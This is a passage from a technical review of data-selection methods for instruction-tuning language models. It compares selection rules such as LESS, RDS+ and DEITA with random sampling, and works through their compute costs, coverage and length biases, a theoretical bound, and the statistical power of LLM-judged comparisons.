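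When all methods used LESS gradients, the best selection rule depended on the budget. Round-robin worked well at small budgets, while the rule based on optimal transport and a related nearest-neighbor rule did better at larger ones. The original LESS rule, which ranks examples by their highest similarity to any query, did consistently worse than the others on three of the five tasks. Nayak and colleagues suspect that it fills the subset with matches for only a few of the queries. Studies that use the original rule may therefore underestimate how well LESS gradients can work for data selection.

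The rankings changed when Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments on 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection with more math, code and multilingual data. RDS+ and GTR now often matched or beat LESS on BBH, HumanEval and GSM8K, while LESS kept its lead on TyDiQA. No selection method was consistently best, and random sampling was again competitive at the larger budgets.

They also tried four newer models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B Base scored higher without instruction tuning than after training on any of the subsets. They suggest that the pool may have contained too little that would help the model on that task, or that test material may have leaked into the model's pretraining data.

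### Why the studies seem to disagree about scale

Ivison and colleagues argue that selection may become particularly useful at large budgets, whereas Nayak and colleagues found that its advantage shrinks as the budget grows. These findings are compatible because Ivison and colleagues count the compute spent on scoring the pool, which is the same at any budget and so makes up a smaller share of the total when the training set is large. Nayak and colleagues compare only the resulting models' scores. The advantage in scores probably depends partly on the budget's share of the pool. A larger pool allows stricter selection at the same budget, while a larger budget from the same pool forces the method to include weaker matches. The selected and random subsets also share more examples as the budget approaches 100% of the pool, where they are identical.

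Ivison and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the verifiable tasks, RDS+ led by an average of 6.8 points when it selected 0.2% of the pool, about 3.5 points at 5 or 6%, and 0.5 points at 20%. This share matters more than the number of examples. Nayak and colleagues' largest budget, 10,000 examples, is 5% of their pool but would be less than 0.2% of the pool of 5.8 million.

The share can't be the whole explanation, because the 20% result also used a stronger model and a different pool. Llama 2 7B scored about 17 on GSM8K after training on random data, so well-chosen examples had a lot of room to raise its score. Llama 3.1 8B already scored 76 after training on a balanced random subset.

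Even with these differences, RDS+ kept some advantage at much larger budgets than Nayak and colleagues tried. On the Tülu 2 pool, it beat balanced random sampling at every size tested below the full pool, up to 2.5 million examples. Without counting the compute used for selection, it matched training on the full pool with 326,000 examples and did better with more than a million.

The two studies share one setup, in which both used RDS+ to choose 10,000 examples from the same pool for Llama 2 7B. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ beat uniform random sampling by 3.7 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on BBH but trailed it by 0.4 on TyDiQA. Nayak and colleagues also found that RDS+ had a clear advantage on GSM8K and that random sampling did well on TyDiQA. The studies differ more on HumanEval, where Ivison and colleagues report a 4.8-point lead for RDS+. That lead amounts to about seven of the 148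 test problems and comes from a single RDS+ run, so chance could easily account for the difference.

Much of the remaining disagreement is due to the choice of tests. More than half of RDS+'s lead over balanced random sampling on the small pool comes from SQuAD and AlpacaEval, and Nayak and colleagues used neither.

A general-purpose method has even less to work with when the budget is a large share of the pool. Le (2026), in *Support or Magnitude?*, chose 30,000 examples from about 100,000 in Tülu 3. At that ratio, a selected subset and a random one share about 9,000 examples by chance. Le's main method traces how much each of a model's internal channels contributes to predicting an example's text, and favors examples that draw on many channels. If pₖ is channel k's share of the total positive contribution, the score is

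exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

The score is 100 when 100 channels contribute equally, and lower when a few dominate. Le trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and ranked six methods on five verifiable benchmarks. The new method had the best average rank, 2.27, and random sampling tied for second at 2.73, ahead of three other methods. The new method's average score on the five benchmarks was only about half a point higher than random sampling's with two of the models, and 0.4 points lower with the third.

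### Selection for reasoning data

Recent work on reasoning data reports larger gains over random sampling, even without a query set. The data pools in this work contain problems with long worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model, and the tests have checkable answers. In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) score each solution by adding up the entropy of the model's predictions at the 0.5% of tokens where it is highest. Entropy is high when the model assigns similar probabilities to several continuations. They use these tokens on the theory that they mark the places where the reasoning could have gone a different way.

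Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on 20% of a pool of about 100,000 examples in each of three subjects. The math score is an average over seven sets of competition problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

| Training data | Math | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 23.86 | 45.86 | 49.06 |
| Longest 20% | 29.05 | 50.82 | 53.84 |
| Highest entropy sum, 20% | 31.34 | 51.96 | 54.43 |
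| Full pool | 31.83 | 47.66 | 58.76 |

The entropy method beat random sampling by 7.5 points in math, 6.1 in science and 5.4 in programming. It also beat random sampling by 7.1 points on a second math pool, and by 4.3 on a third with a 4-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues report one random score per setting, but unlucky draws probably don't explain margins this large on five pools.

Most of the gain may come from length. Choosing the longest solutions achieved about 70% of the improvement in math and almost 90% in programming. The entropy score favors long solutions because it is a sum over a fixed percentage of the tokens, so it counts 50 tokens in a 10,000-token solution but only 5 in a 1,000-token one. Long solutions also give the model more text to train on.

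To check whether the score only reflected length, Li and colleagues compared solutions of similar length. Among the shortest, training on the high-scoring ones gave an accuracy of 15.57, compared with 5.50 for the low-scoring ones. The score therefore reflects more than length, but comparing high-scoring with low-scoring solutions doesn't show how much selection would gain over a random subset of similar length. In another experiment, they chose among several correct solutions to the same problem, which kept the mix of problems nearly constant. Selection then beat random choice by only 0.8 to 1.6 points.

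Other methods select solutions to which the model already assigns high probability, which can fail when the solutions come from several stronger models. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) traces one cause to the first token of each reasoning step, which is usually hard to predict. First tokens make up a smaller share of long steps, so the average probability of those steps is higher whether or not the reasoning is better. Correcting for this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy from 36.5 to 47.5 on one dataset. The paper's main comparisons have no random baseline, so part of that gain may be due to how poorly the original method performed. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) similarly reports that training on data from the stronger models whose solutions looked most probable could produce less accurate students.

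The best choice also depends on the model being trained. According to *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026), probable solutions help small models improve quickly and steadily, but less probable ones become more useful for larger models that train for longer. A selection rule that beats random sampling with a small model and a short training run may therefore do no better than random sampling, or do worse, with a larger model.

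## Is selection worth its computing cost?

A selected subset can beat a random one of the same size and still be a poor use of compute, because the developer could have skipped the scoring and trained on more random examples. For a single run on a few thousand examples, scoring a large pool with a full-sized model usually isn't worth the compute. Selection makes more sense when the subset is large or several training runs share the scores. A much smaller model can sometimes do the scoring with little compute.

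### Counting the operations

Most methods have to score every example in the pool before selecting any. The compute they need therefore grows with the size of the pool and hardly depends on how many examples they keep. Choosing 1,000 examples takes about as much compute as choosing 10,000 from the same pool.

By a standard estimate, a model with N parameters needs 2N arithmetic operations per token to read a text and 6N to train on it. Suppose a model with Nₛ parameters reads a pool of P examples once, and a model with Nₜ parameters then makes E training passes over D of them. If the selected examples are of average length, scoring and training cost the same when

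D = P × Nₛ / (3 × E × Nₜ)

Ivison and colleagues used one 7-billion-parameter model for both scoring and training, and trained for two passes. Scoring their pool of 5.8 million examples therefore takes as much compute as training on a sixth of it, or about 970,000 examples. At a budget of 10,000 examples, scoring takes 97 times as much compute as training, and the same total compute would train the model on 980,000 random examples.

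Scoring can take more compute than training and still be worthwhile, as long as the selected subset beats the larger random subset that the same total compute would allow. By this test, Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ was worthwhile only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more. By the formula above, a random subset using the same total compute would have about 1.3 million examples. Their published compute formula counts the pass over the pool twice, apparently by mistake. If their chart uses that formula, RDS+ may break even at a smaller compute budget.

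Selection looks much better when compared with training on the full pool. Training on those 326,000 examples matched training on all 5.8 million, and scoring plus training took only about 22% of the operations. A developer who would otherwise sample at random saves no computation until the budget is large.

LESS needs far more compute than RDS+ because it computes gradients, at 6N operations per token, for several checkpoints saved during its trial run. With three checkpoints, scoring the pool takes 18N operations per token, one and a half times the 12N needed to train on the whole pool for two passes. Ivison and colleagues did not have enough compute to run LESS on their full pool.

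### What the studies paid

Diddee and Ippolito based their cost estimates on the price of renting a machine with eight A6000 GPUs, about $8 an hour. AlpaGasus needs no GPUs for selection, so its cost is what OpenAI charges for grading with ChatGPT.

| Pool | AlpaGasus | DEITA | IFD | Training on the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | $50 | $130 | $427 | $216 |
| FLAN | $21 | $57 | $188 | $29 |
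| Alpaca | $13 | $34 | $111 | $16 |
| Dolly | $4 | $10 | $32 | $5 |

IFD cost about twice as much as full training on Evol-Instruct and six to seven times as much on the other three pools. DEITA was cheaper than full training only on Evol-Instruct, while AlpaGasus was cheaper on all four pools. Trying all three methods on Evol-Instruct would cost about $607. These figures exclude the cost of training on the selected subset.

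The operation counts suggest IFD should be much cheaper than this. It runs the model on each response twice, which takes at most 4N operations per token, while the three training passes that Diddee and Ippolito used take 18N. Their timings suggest the software was slow. Computing the losses for 1,000 examples took 15 minutes, but training on 1,000 Alpaca examples took just over two minutes. For DEITA, faster inference software cut the time to score 1,000 examples from 120 minutes to 2. The dollar figures show what a developer would have paid to run this code in 2024, and a better implementation of IFD could cost far less.

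Some methods became impractical on larger pools. Xia and colleagues gave up on NUGGETS, which uses each pool example as a demonstration and measures how much it helps the model predict a fixed set of other answers. With a set of 1,000 answers, a pool of a million examples would require a billion predictions. They estimated that this would take more than 2,000 hours on 40 A100 GPUs, or 80,000 GPU-hours. They also dropped DQ because it needed over a terabyte of memory.

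DiverseEvol took five to seven days on eight A100s with only three rounds of selection. ZIP needed no GPUs but took about seven days to choose 50,000 examples. Its running time depends on how many examples it selects, because it recompresses candidates for every batch of 100 it adds. Each method clearly beat random sampling in only one of the eight settings.

RDS+ is quick by comparison, but it still takes much longer than a small training run. Ivison and colleagues needed 87 hours of H100 time to process the 4.8 million examples in their Tülu 3 pool, while training on 10,000 examples took about half an hour on one H100.

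### Methods compared at equal compute

In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), Junjie Oscar Yin and Alexander Rush include the scoring cost in the budget itself. Selection papers usually look for the best subset of at most K examples. Yin and Rush let K stand for total compute, and look for the best subset S of the pool 𝒟 that satisfies

C_train(S) + Σ C_score(x) ≤ K, summed over every x in 𝒟

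They trained more than 600 models on 2.5% to 100% of a pool of about 271,000 examples, with three to five runs per setting. The target tasks were MMLU, BBH and IFEval. They compared random sampling with four methods: BM25, which matches words; a small embedding model with 220 million parameters; perplexity; and LESS. A 7-billion-parameter model computed the perplexities and the gradients for LESS, even when the data was for training a larger model.

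The table compares their estimates of the compute needed for scoring with the compute needed to train each Llama 2 model once on the whole pool. The training figures are calculated from their figures for operations per token.

| Method | Operations for scoring | Share of a full 7B run | Share of a full 13B run | Share of a full 70B run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 × 10⁸ | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
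| Embedding model | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 34% | 18% | 3% |
| LESS | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 184% | 98% | 17% |

When only training compute counted, LESS consistently did best and perplexity came second. When scoring compute was included, BM25 and the embedding model gave much better results than either for the 7B model at the same total compute. This is expected for LESS, because its scoring takes much more compute than training the 7B model on every example. BM25 and the embedding model also did better with Llama 3 8B and generally with Llama 2 13B, although perplexity became more competitive with the 13B model at larger budgets. The 70B model was the first on which perplexity and LESS outperformed BM25 and the embedding model, once the subset exceeded 5% of the training tokens.

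To estimate where the balance tips, Yin and Rush fitted a curve to each method's results:

score = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) × (1 − exp(−λ × C / C_full))

P₀ is the score before tuning, P_max is the ceiling, C is the compute for selection and training together, and C_full is the compute for training on the whole pool. A method with a higher λ improves the score faster as compute increases. Extrapolation from the 7B and 13B runs suggests that perplexity is worth the compute when the trained model is about five times as large as the scoring model, and LESS when it is about ten times as large. The 70B results are consistent with both estimates but test only a ten-to-one ratio.

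Those ratios also depend on how long the model trains. Yin and Rush made only one pass over the data, while Ivison and colleagues made two and Diddee and Ippolito three. A second pass doubles the training compute but leaves the scoring compute unchanged, so scoring takes a smaller share of the total, just as it would if the trained model were twice as large. With several passes, compute-heavy selection methods might therefore be worthwhile at smaller ratios than five and ten.

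Any improvement BM25 brings over random sampling requires almost no extra compute. But BM25 needs a query set, and the results don't cover general-purpose selection, where the developer has no target task to match.

### Reusing the scores

Developers often train many models on the same pool, so counting all of the selection computation against one training run can overstate how much it adds per model. In the original LESS setup, the trial run took 6 hours on one A100, and computing gradients for the pool took 48 hours. Picking a subset for each task from the stored gradients then took less than a minute.

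LESS needed several tasks to justify its initial compute. Yin and Rush divided that compute among different numbers of tasks and compared the results with the best available for the same compute. With the 7B model on MMLU, LESS matched the best results when 10 tasks shared the initial compute and beat them at 20. With the 13B model on IFEval, it matched them at 2 tasks and beat them at 5. LESS could therefore be worthwhile for a company that trains many specialized models, but not for a researcher with one task.

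Reusing a selected subset works less well if the best subset changes with the length of training. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, describes work in which easier examples helped more when compute was limited and harder or more varied ones helped more when it was plentiful. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) argues that no method consistently beats the others, or random selection, across compute budgets, and proposes a method that accounts for the budget.

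### Scoring with a smaller model

A small model can also score data for a large one. GPT-2 does this in *Superfiltering*, the method from Li and colleagues that beat random sampling in all six answer-divergence settings.

Ivison and colleagues tried RDS+ with eight scoring models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on a pool of 100,000 examples, and trained eight models on each selection. Average scores ranged only from 60.5 to 63.0. The average was 61.9 with the smallest scoring model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and highest with Llama 2 7B, so larger scoring models brought no benefit. Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.7 when trained on data selected with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, compared with 82.1 when trained on data selected with itself.

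A small scoring model greatly reduces the compute needed for selection. When Qwen 1.5B scores examples for a 70B model that trains for two passes, scoring the whole pool takes as much compute as training on 1/280 of it. For a pool of 5.8 million examples, that is about 21,000 examples, down from 970,000 when the scoring and trained models are the same size. This experiment shows that small models choose about as well as large ones, but it had no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much either improves on random sampling.

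Nayak and colleagues tested LESS with small models and included random sampling as a baseline. They used gradients from two 135-million-parameter models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, to choose training data for Llama 2 7B. The data chosen with either model matched or beat random sampling on all five tasks, and sometimes beat data chosen with Llama 2 7B's own gradients. By the operation counts, scoring their pool of 198,000 examples with Llama 2 7B takes about twice as much computation as training Llama 2 7B on the whole pool. Scoring it with a 135-million-parameter model takes only about as much as training Llama 2 7B on 8,000 examples.

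Neither size nor the amount of pretraining is enough to predict whether a small model will work for scoring. Pythia-160M is slightly larger than the SmolLM models but did no better than random sampling on several tasks. SmolLM2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, compared with 600 billion for SmolLM, but it was clearly better only on some tasks at small budgets. A developer may have to test several scoring models, and each test includes training the large model, which uses up part of the compute that selection saves.

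*Active Learning for Scalable Data Selection in Instruction Tuning* (2026) updates the training subset over several rounds, using a much smaller model to guide the choice with negligible compute. On Llama 3 8B, the method consistently matched or beat random selection while using fewer training examples. Even when it only matches random selection, it saves compute as long as running the small model takes less compute than training on the examples it leaves out.

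## Why do random subsets do so well?

Random subsets do well mainly because they keep roughly the same mix of examples as the pool. Selection scores narrow that mix, often by favoring short or long texts. Many pools are also so repetitive that models trained on very different subsets perform about equally well, and the advantage of targeted methods shrinks as the budget grows. The evidence for these explanations varies in strength, and none of them implies that a random subset is the best possible one.

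### A random subset resembles the pool

Pandia and colleagues make the most direct case for coverage. They tested five difficulty scores on three multiple-choice datasets, Social IQa (social situations), CommonsenseQA, and CosmosQA (reading comprehension combined with common sense). Four of the scores are perplexity, V-usable information, and the average and variability of the correct response's probability during training. The fifth, variance of gradients (VoG), measures how much an example's gradients change during training, on the theory that they settle early for easy examples.

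Pandia and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 1% to 75% of each dataset. Random selection was competitive throughout and often came first. For both models, the best difficulty score was variability on Social IQa and VoG on the other two datasets. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that difficulty scores always fall behind random selection, but in the current paper they write only "often."

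To measure coverage, they embed every training example with the untuned model and group the embeddings into k clusters. If P(j) is the share of the pool in cluster j, Q(j) the subset's share, and M(j) the average of the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σⱼ P(j) log(P(j) / M(j)) + ½ Σⱼ Q(j) log(Q(j) / M(j))

With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0, when the subset has the pool's exact proportions, to 1, when the subset and the pool share no clusters. The table shows the calculation for an invented pool with three clusters.

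| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Random subset | 46% | 32% | 22% | 0.001 |
| Hardest examples | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.18 |
| Equal numbers from each cluster | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.025 |

For the hardest examples, the averages M are 30%, 30% and 40%. The sum over P is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.4) = 0.168, and the sum over Q is 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.4) = 0.192. Cluster 2 adds nothing because its share is the same in P and Q. Adding half of each sum gives 0.18.

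The result depends on the number of clusters, k, so Pandia and colleagues averaged over many values of k, with ten clusterings for each. Random selection had the lowest average divergence on every dataset, with both models and at every subset size.

A random subset resembles the pool largely by construction, because its proportions differ from the pool's only by chance. For k clusters and a budget of B examples, the expected divergence is about (k − 1) / (8B ln 2). With three clusters, that is 0.004 for 100 examples and 0.00004 for 10,000. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so 10,000 random examples represent a pool of a million about as well as they represent one of 100,000. If one example in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a random subset of 10,000 contains ten of them on average. The chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000, compared with 61% for a subset of 500.

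Pandia and colleagues then compared divergence with accuracy. The rank correlations ranged from −0.71 to −0.90 across the six combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as divergence rose. But these correlations overstate the evidence for coverage because they combine subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the pool can't have a divergence above 0.14, however badly it's chosen, while a 1% subset can reach 0.96. Larger subsets also usually give higher accuracy, so size alone would tend to produce a negative correlation. Comparing subsets of equal size would separate the two effects. The researchers say they haven't established that coverage causes the better results.

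### Sampling one example from every cluster

A stronger test of the coverage explanation is to vary coverage and measure accuracy. For a budget of B examples, Pandia and colleagues divided the pool into B clusters and drew one random example from each. On the three multiple-choice datasets, this method roughly matched random selection and only occasionally beat it, although its accuracy rose more steadily with subset size. This result is consistent with the coverage explanation, since a random subset already covers a narrow dataset well, but it is also consistent with extra coverage making no difference.

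Tülu 3 is a better test because it mixes many kinds of task. Pandia and colleagues reduced it to 50,000 examples and trained OLMo 2 7B on small fractions of them.

| Benchmark and method | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| MMLU, one per cluster | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 |
| MMLU, highest perplexity | 61.6 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 61.5 | 61.7 |
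| BBH, random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| BBH, one per cluster | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 |
| BBH, highest perplexity | 11.5 | 47.2 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 48.3 |
| HumanEval, random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 |
| HumanEval, one per cluster | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 |
| HumanEval, highest perplexity | 6.5 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 31.4 |

The cluster method beat random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one, with an average lead of 0.7 points. Its lead was most consistent on MMLU. On HumanEval it lost at the two smallest budgets, including by 4.7 points at the 5% budget. Random selection's HumanEval scores rose and fell by more than five points from one budget to the next, so gaps of three or four points there may be noise.

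The differences at 1%, or 500 examples, are much larger. Selecting the highest-perplexity examples gave a BBH score of 11.5, against 47.4 for random selection, and selecting for variability gave 7.5. Both methods recovered when the subset grew to 5%. VoG and low confidence still scored above 45 at 1%, so selecting for difficulty doesn't always cause a collapse. Random sampling avoids the risk without anyone having to know which difficulty scores cause it.

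Drawing one example per cluster doesn't minimize the divergence, because clusters differ in size and the method gives small ones more weight than they have in the pool. In the three-cluster example, drawing equal numbers from each cluster gives a divergence of 0.025, many times that of the random subset. The results on Tülu 3 therefore suggest that including every kind of example may matter more than matching the pool's proportions.

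Selecting for difficulty as well as coverage didn't help. When Pandia and colleagues took the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead of a random one, accuracy didn't improve, and at small budgets it sometimes fell. They also tried D² Pruning, which balances difficulty and diversity. It sometimes came first on Social IQa but did consistently worse than random selection at small budgets on the other two datasets. They speculate that difficult examples suit classifiers, which only need to learn the boundary between a few labels, while a language model has to keep more general abilities during tuning.

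### Scores also select for length

Features that have little to do with an example's quality, most commonly length, can affect its score and therefore whether it is selected. Xia and colleagues say IFD is biased toward short examples because short texts tend to have very high perplexity. Total cross-entropy is instead biased toward long responses, largely regardless of the instruction, so the subset includes simple requests with very long answers.

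DEITA combines two scores with opposing length biases. Its complexity score strongly favors long sequences, according to Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*. Cui and colleagues note that its quality score tends to favor shorter examples. They found that 50,000 examples DEITA had chosen from Tülu 3 had an average quality score of 3.776, slightly below the 3.848 of a random subset. Because DEITA multiplies the two scores, high complexity probably outweighed low quality for many of its choices.

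Targeted methods have length biases too. Nayak and colleagues found that LESS selected shorter sequences than RDS+ and GTR on all five tasks. They suspect that RDS+ and GTR became more competitive at larger budgets partly because their examples were longer.

Stricter selection magnifies these biases. Suppose that score and length both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. The top 20% by score will be 0.7 standard deviations longer than average, and the top 1% will be 1.3 standard deviations longer. Choosing the same number of examples from a larger pool means keeping a smaller fraction, so the subset becomes more biased. Random selection adds no such bias at any pool size. The increased bias may be why IFD and the perplexity rules got worse when Ivison and colleagues expanded the pool from 200,000 examples to 5.8 million.

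Xia and colleagues tested whether adding diversity would improve score-based selection. They grouped the pool into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each cluster instead of from the whole pool. The table shows the resulting change in each method's average score, in points. Blanks mark comparisons where the original scores look like copying errors.

| Method | OpenHermes, Qwen2, 10,000 | OpenHermes, Llama 3, 10,000 | WildChat, Qwen2, 50,000 | WildChat, Llama 3, 50,000 |
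|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +3.22 | +4.93 | −1.67 | −1.84 |
| IFD | −0.53 | +2.38 | +1.27 | |
| LESS | +0.89 | +0.47 | +1.13 | |
| SelectIT | +0.03 | −0.22 | −0.88 | |

Cross-entropy improved by three to five points on OpenHermes but got worse on WildChat. If selected subsets vary between runs as much as Xia and colleagues' random draws did, two single runs must differ by about 1.9 points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. Only three of the 13 changes are that large, and all three are gains on OpenHermes. With 16 sources, OpenHermes has more kinds of data that selection by score could leave out entirely.

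Those gains are also uneven. With Qwen2, all of cross-entropy's improvement came from GSM8K, and the other five scores fell slightly. With Llama 3, five of the six scores rose. Clustering also changed IFD's results with Qwen2 far more than the average suggests, raising MMLU by 10 points and lowering HumanEval by 9.

Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality in large pools, and that random sampling does well because it preserves the original distribution. But selecting within clusters also weakens the effect of the score, because it includes lower-scoring examples from some clusters. This alone would reduce the damage from a harmful score. Drawing at random from the top half of the ranking, without clusters, would help separate this effect from that of diversity.

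On OpenHermes, none of the eight clustered subsets reached the average of the random draws. Clustering seems to have undone some of the harm from selection without adding a benefit of its own. With Qwen2 on WildChat, LESS with clusters beat the random average by about 1.5 points, barely enough to distinguish it from the random draws.

### Many different subsets work about equally well

The exact choice of examples often matters little because the data is redundant. In Pandia and colleagues' experiments, accuracy leveled off by about half the data. Ineffective training doesn't explain this plateau, because they chose datasets on which tuning helps, and training on the full datasets raised accuracy by 12 to 25 points.

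Larger mixtures show a similar pattern. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 50,000 random examples from Tülu 3, about 5% of the pool. Averaged over verifiable and judged benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter model came within 1.4 points of its score with the full pool, and the 4-billion-parameter model within 1.6. The smaller model's scores improved substantially between 10,000 and 50,000 examples but changed little between 50,000 and 100,000.

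Two methods can choose largely different examples and still produce equally good models, as long as each subset has enough of every kind of example. This fits the results of Nayak and colleagues, who formed subgroups within the nearest tenth of their pool and got nearly the same test accuracy from each. Such a tie means only that the remaining differences are too small to matter at that budget, not that the individual examples are equally useful.

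Redundancy varies by skill, however. Llama 3 kept improving on GSM8K well beyond 10,000 random OpenHermes examples, even though its MMLU score barely changed.

### Larger budgets leave less room for targeted selection

Nayak and colleagues proved a limit on how much a targeted subset can improve on a random one. Let D be the pool, Q the query set and B the budget. S* is the subset of size B closest to the query set, and R is a random sample of the same size. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the models trained on R and S* satisfy

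L(θ_R) − L(θ_S*) ≤ C × [ C_d Δ B^(−1/d) + Δ √(ln(1/δ) / (2B)) + W(D, Q) + W(S*, Q) ]

The left side is the targeted subset's advantage, measured as the difference in test loss. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that examples in one set would have to move to match the other. Δ is the greatest distance between examples in the pool, d is the number of dimensions, and C_d is a constant that depends only on d.

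The proof has three steps:

1. Under the theorem's assumptions, two training sets that lie close together produce models with similar test losses. The difference is at most C times the Wasserstein distance between the sets.
2. The distance from R to S* can't exceed the length of a detour from R to the pool, from the pool to the query set, and from the query set to S*.
3. A random sample gets closer to the pool as it grows, which gives the two terms that contain B.

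As B increases, those two terms shrink and the limit on the targeted subset's advantage falls.

The first step requires the training loss to be strongly convex in the model's parameters, meaning that it forms a single bowl with curvature of at least μ everywhere. It also requires smoothness, meaning that the gradient changes at a rate of at most G as the example changes, and the loss changes at a rate of at most K as the parameters change. The constant C is KG/μ. Neural networks don't have a single-bowl loss, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the language models in these experiments.

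Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem gives only an upper bound, so the advantage can be anywhere below that limit, including zero or less. The theorem also concerns the closest possible subset, which practical methods only approximate. Its bound is on test loss, which can improve without any gain in accuracy.

The limit falls very slowly in high dimensions. With the 8,192 dimensions that LESS uses, raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers B^(−1/d) only from 0.9992 to 0.9989. The square-root term falls faster, from 0.055Δ to 0.012Δ if δ is 0.05. Nayak and colleagues note that the data may vary along far fewer dimensions, which would make the limit fall faster.

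The last two terms keep the limit above zero. W(D, Q) doesn't depend on the budget, and when the budget equals the whole pool, S* is the pool, so the two terms add up to 2W(D, Q). The random subsets in the main experiments, unlike the theorem's random sample, can't contain the same example twice. At that budget they would also be the whole pool, and the real advantage would be zero. The theorem therefore misses part of why selected and random subsets converge, which is that they share more of their examples as the budget grows.

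The distance W(D, Q) is small when the pool already resembles the target task. Targeted selection then has less to correct, so random sampling should do well. Random sampling was competitive at larger budgets on Dolci Instruct, which Nayak and colleagues attribute to careful curation of the pool.

The loss gap between LESS and random sampling on MMLU-Pro shrank as the budget grew, which is the direction the theorem suggests. For three of the selection rules, the gap fell no faster than B^(−1/d) up to 2,500 examples. But that reference curve is almost flat, so the match mainly shows that the gap hardly changed over that range. Each LESS result also came from a single run.

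A random subset can nearly match a targeted one if the budget is large enough. Suppose 1% of a pool helps with a task and the model needs about 100 such examples before its score levels off. A perfect targeted method could select just those 100. A random subset of 1,000 would contain only about 10 useful examples, but one of 10,000 would contain about 100, and most of the targeted method's advantage would disappear. If only 0.01% of the pool were useful, a random subset would need about a million examples to include 100 useful ones.

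### Random subsets copy the pool's flaws

Covering the pool well helps only if the pool itself is good. A random subset keeps the pool's imbalance, which is why taking equal numbers of examples from each source sometimes did much better in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. It also keeps the pool's errors. If 10% of the responses are wrong, a random subset of 10,000 will contain about 1,000 wrong responses, give or take a few dozen. A larger subset makes that share more predictable but doesn't reduce it.

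Selection should therefore help more in noisier pools. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* reports its clearest gains over the full pool on CoT, which the researchers consider noisy, with gains of 4.89 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 3.29 for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. But the evidence is mixed. Qwen gained more over the full pool on Alpaca-GPT4 (5.04 points), and its largest lead over random sampling was not on CoT either.

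Cui and colleagues tried to improve quality without losing diversity. They measured diversity by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the examples' embeddings vary. Their selected subset had an effective rank of 158 and an average quality score of 4.99, compared with 156 and 3.85 for a random subset. So a subset can be as varied as a random one and score much higher on quality. But H-MSAE, their selection method, uses the same scorer to choose examples, so the higher score isn't independent evidence of better data.

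Their results also show that diversity alone doesn't determine how well a subset works. MIG's subset had the lowest effective rank of the five they measured (149), yet it beat random selection with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. It led by only 0.5 and 0.3 points on verifiable benchmarks but by about 3.5 points on judged ones.

Removing the quality score from H-MSAE while keeping its coverage rule lowered Qwen3-1.7B's results by 0.9 points on verifiable benchmarks and 2.0 on judged ones. The verifiable drop is small enough to be noise. The larger judged drop could mean that the quality score had led to better answers, or to a style that the judge prefers.

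## How small a difference can an LLM-judged comparison detect?

On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, an LLM-judged comparison can reliably detect a true win rate of about 55% or more if the judge makes no mistakes. On 300 prompts, the minimum is about 58%. Judge errors and random variation in training raise these minimums, so a tie on such a test doesn't rule out a real difference of several points.

A measured win rate can differ from the true one for four reasons. The test uses one sample of prompts, and other prompts would give a somewhat different result. The judge may change its verdict when it compares the same two answers again. It may also pick the worse answer every time it compares them. Finally, retraining the models or drawing a different random subset could change the result.

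### Too few prompts

The simplest calculation treats each verdict as an independent vote for one of the two models. If p is the true win rate and n the number of prompts, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Near a 50% win rate, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points for 300 prompts, the number Diddee and Ippolito used, and 1.8 points for 805. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true value, so two equally good models could produce a win rate of 45% or 55% on 300 prompts.

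The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96 standard errors from 50%. A true lead of exactly that size would fall short of the threshold half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the true lead must be about 2.8 standard errors. If d is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, the number of prompts needed is

n = (2.8 × 0.5 / d)²

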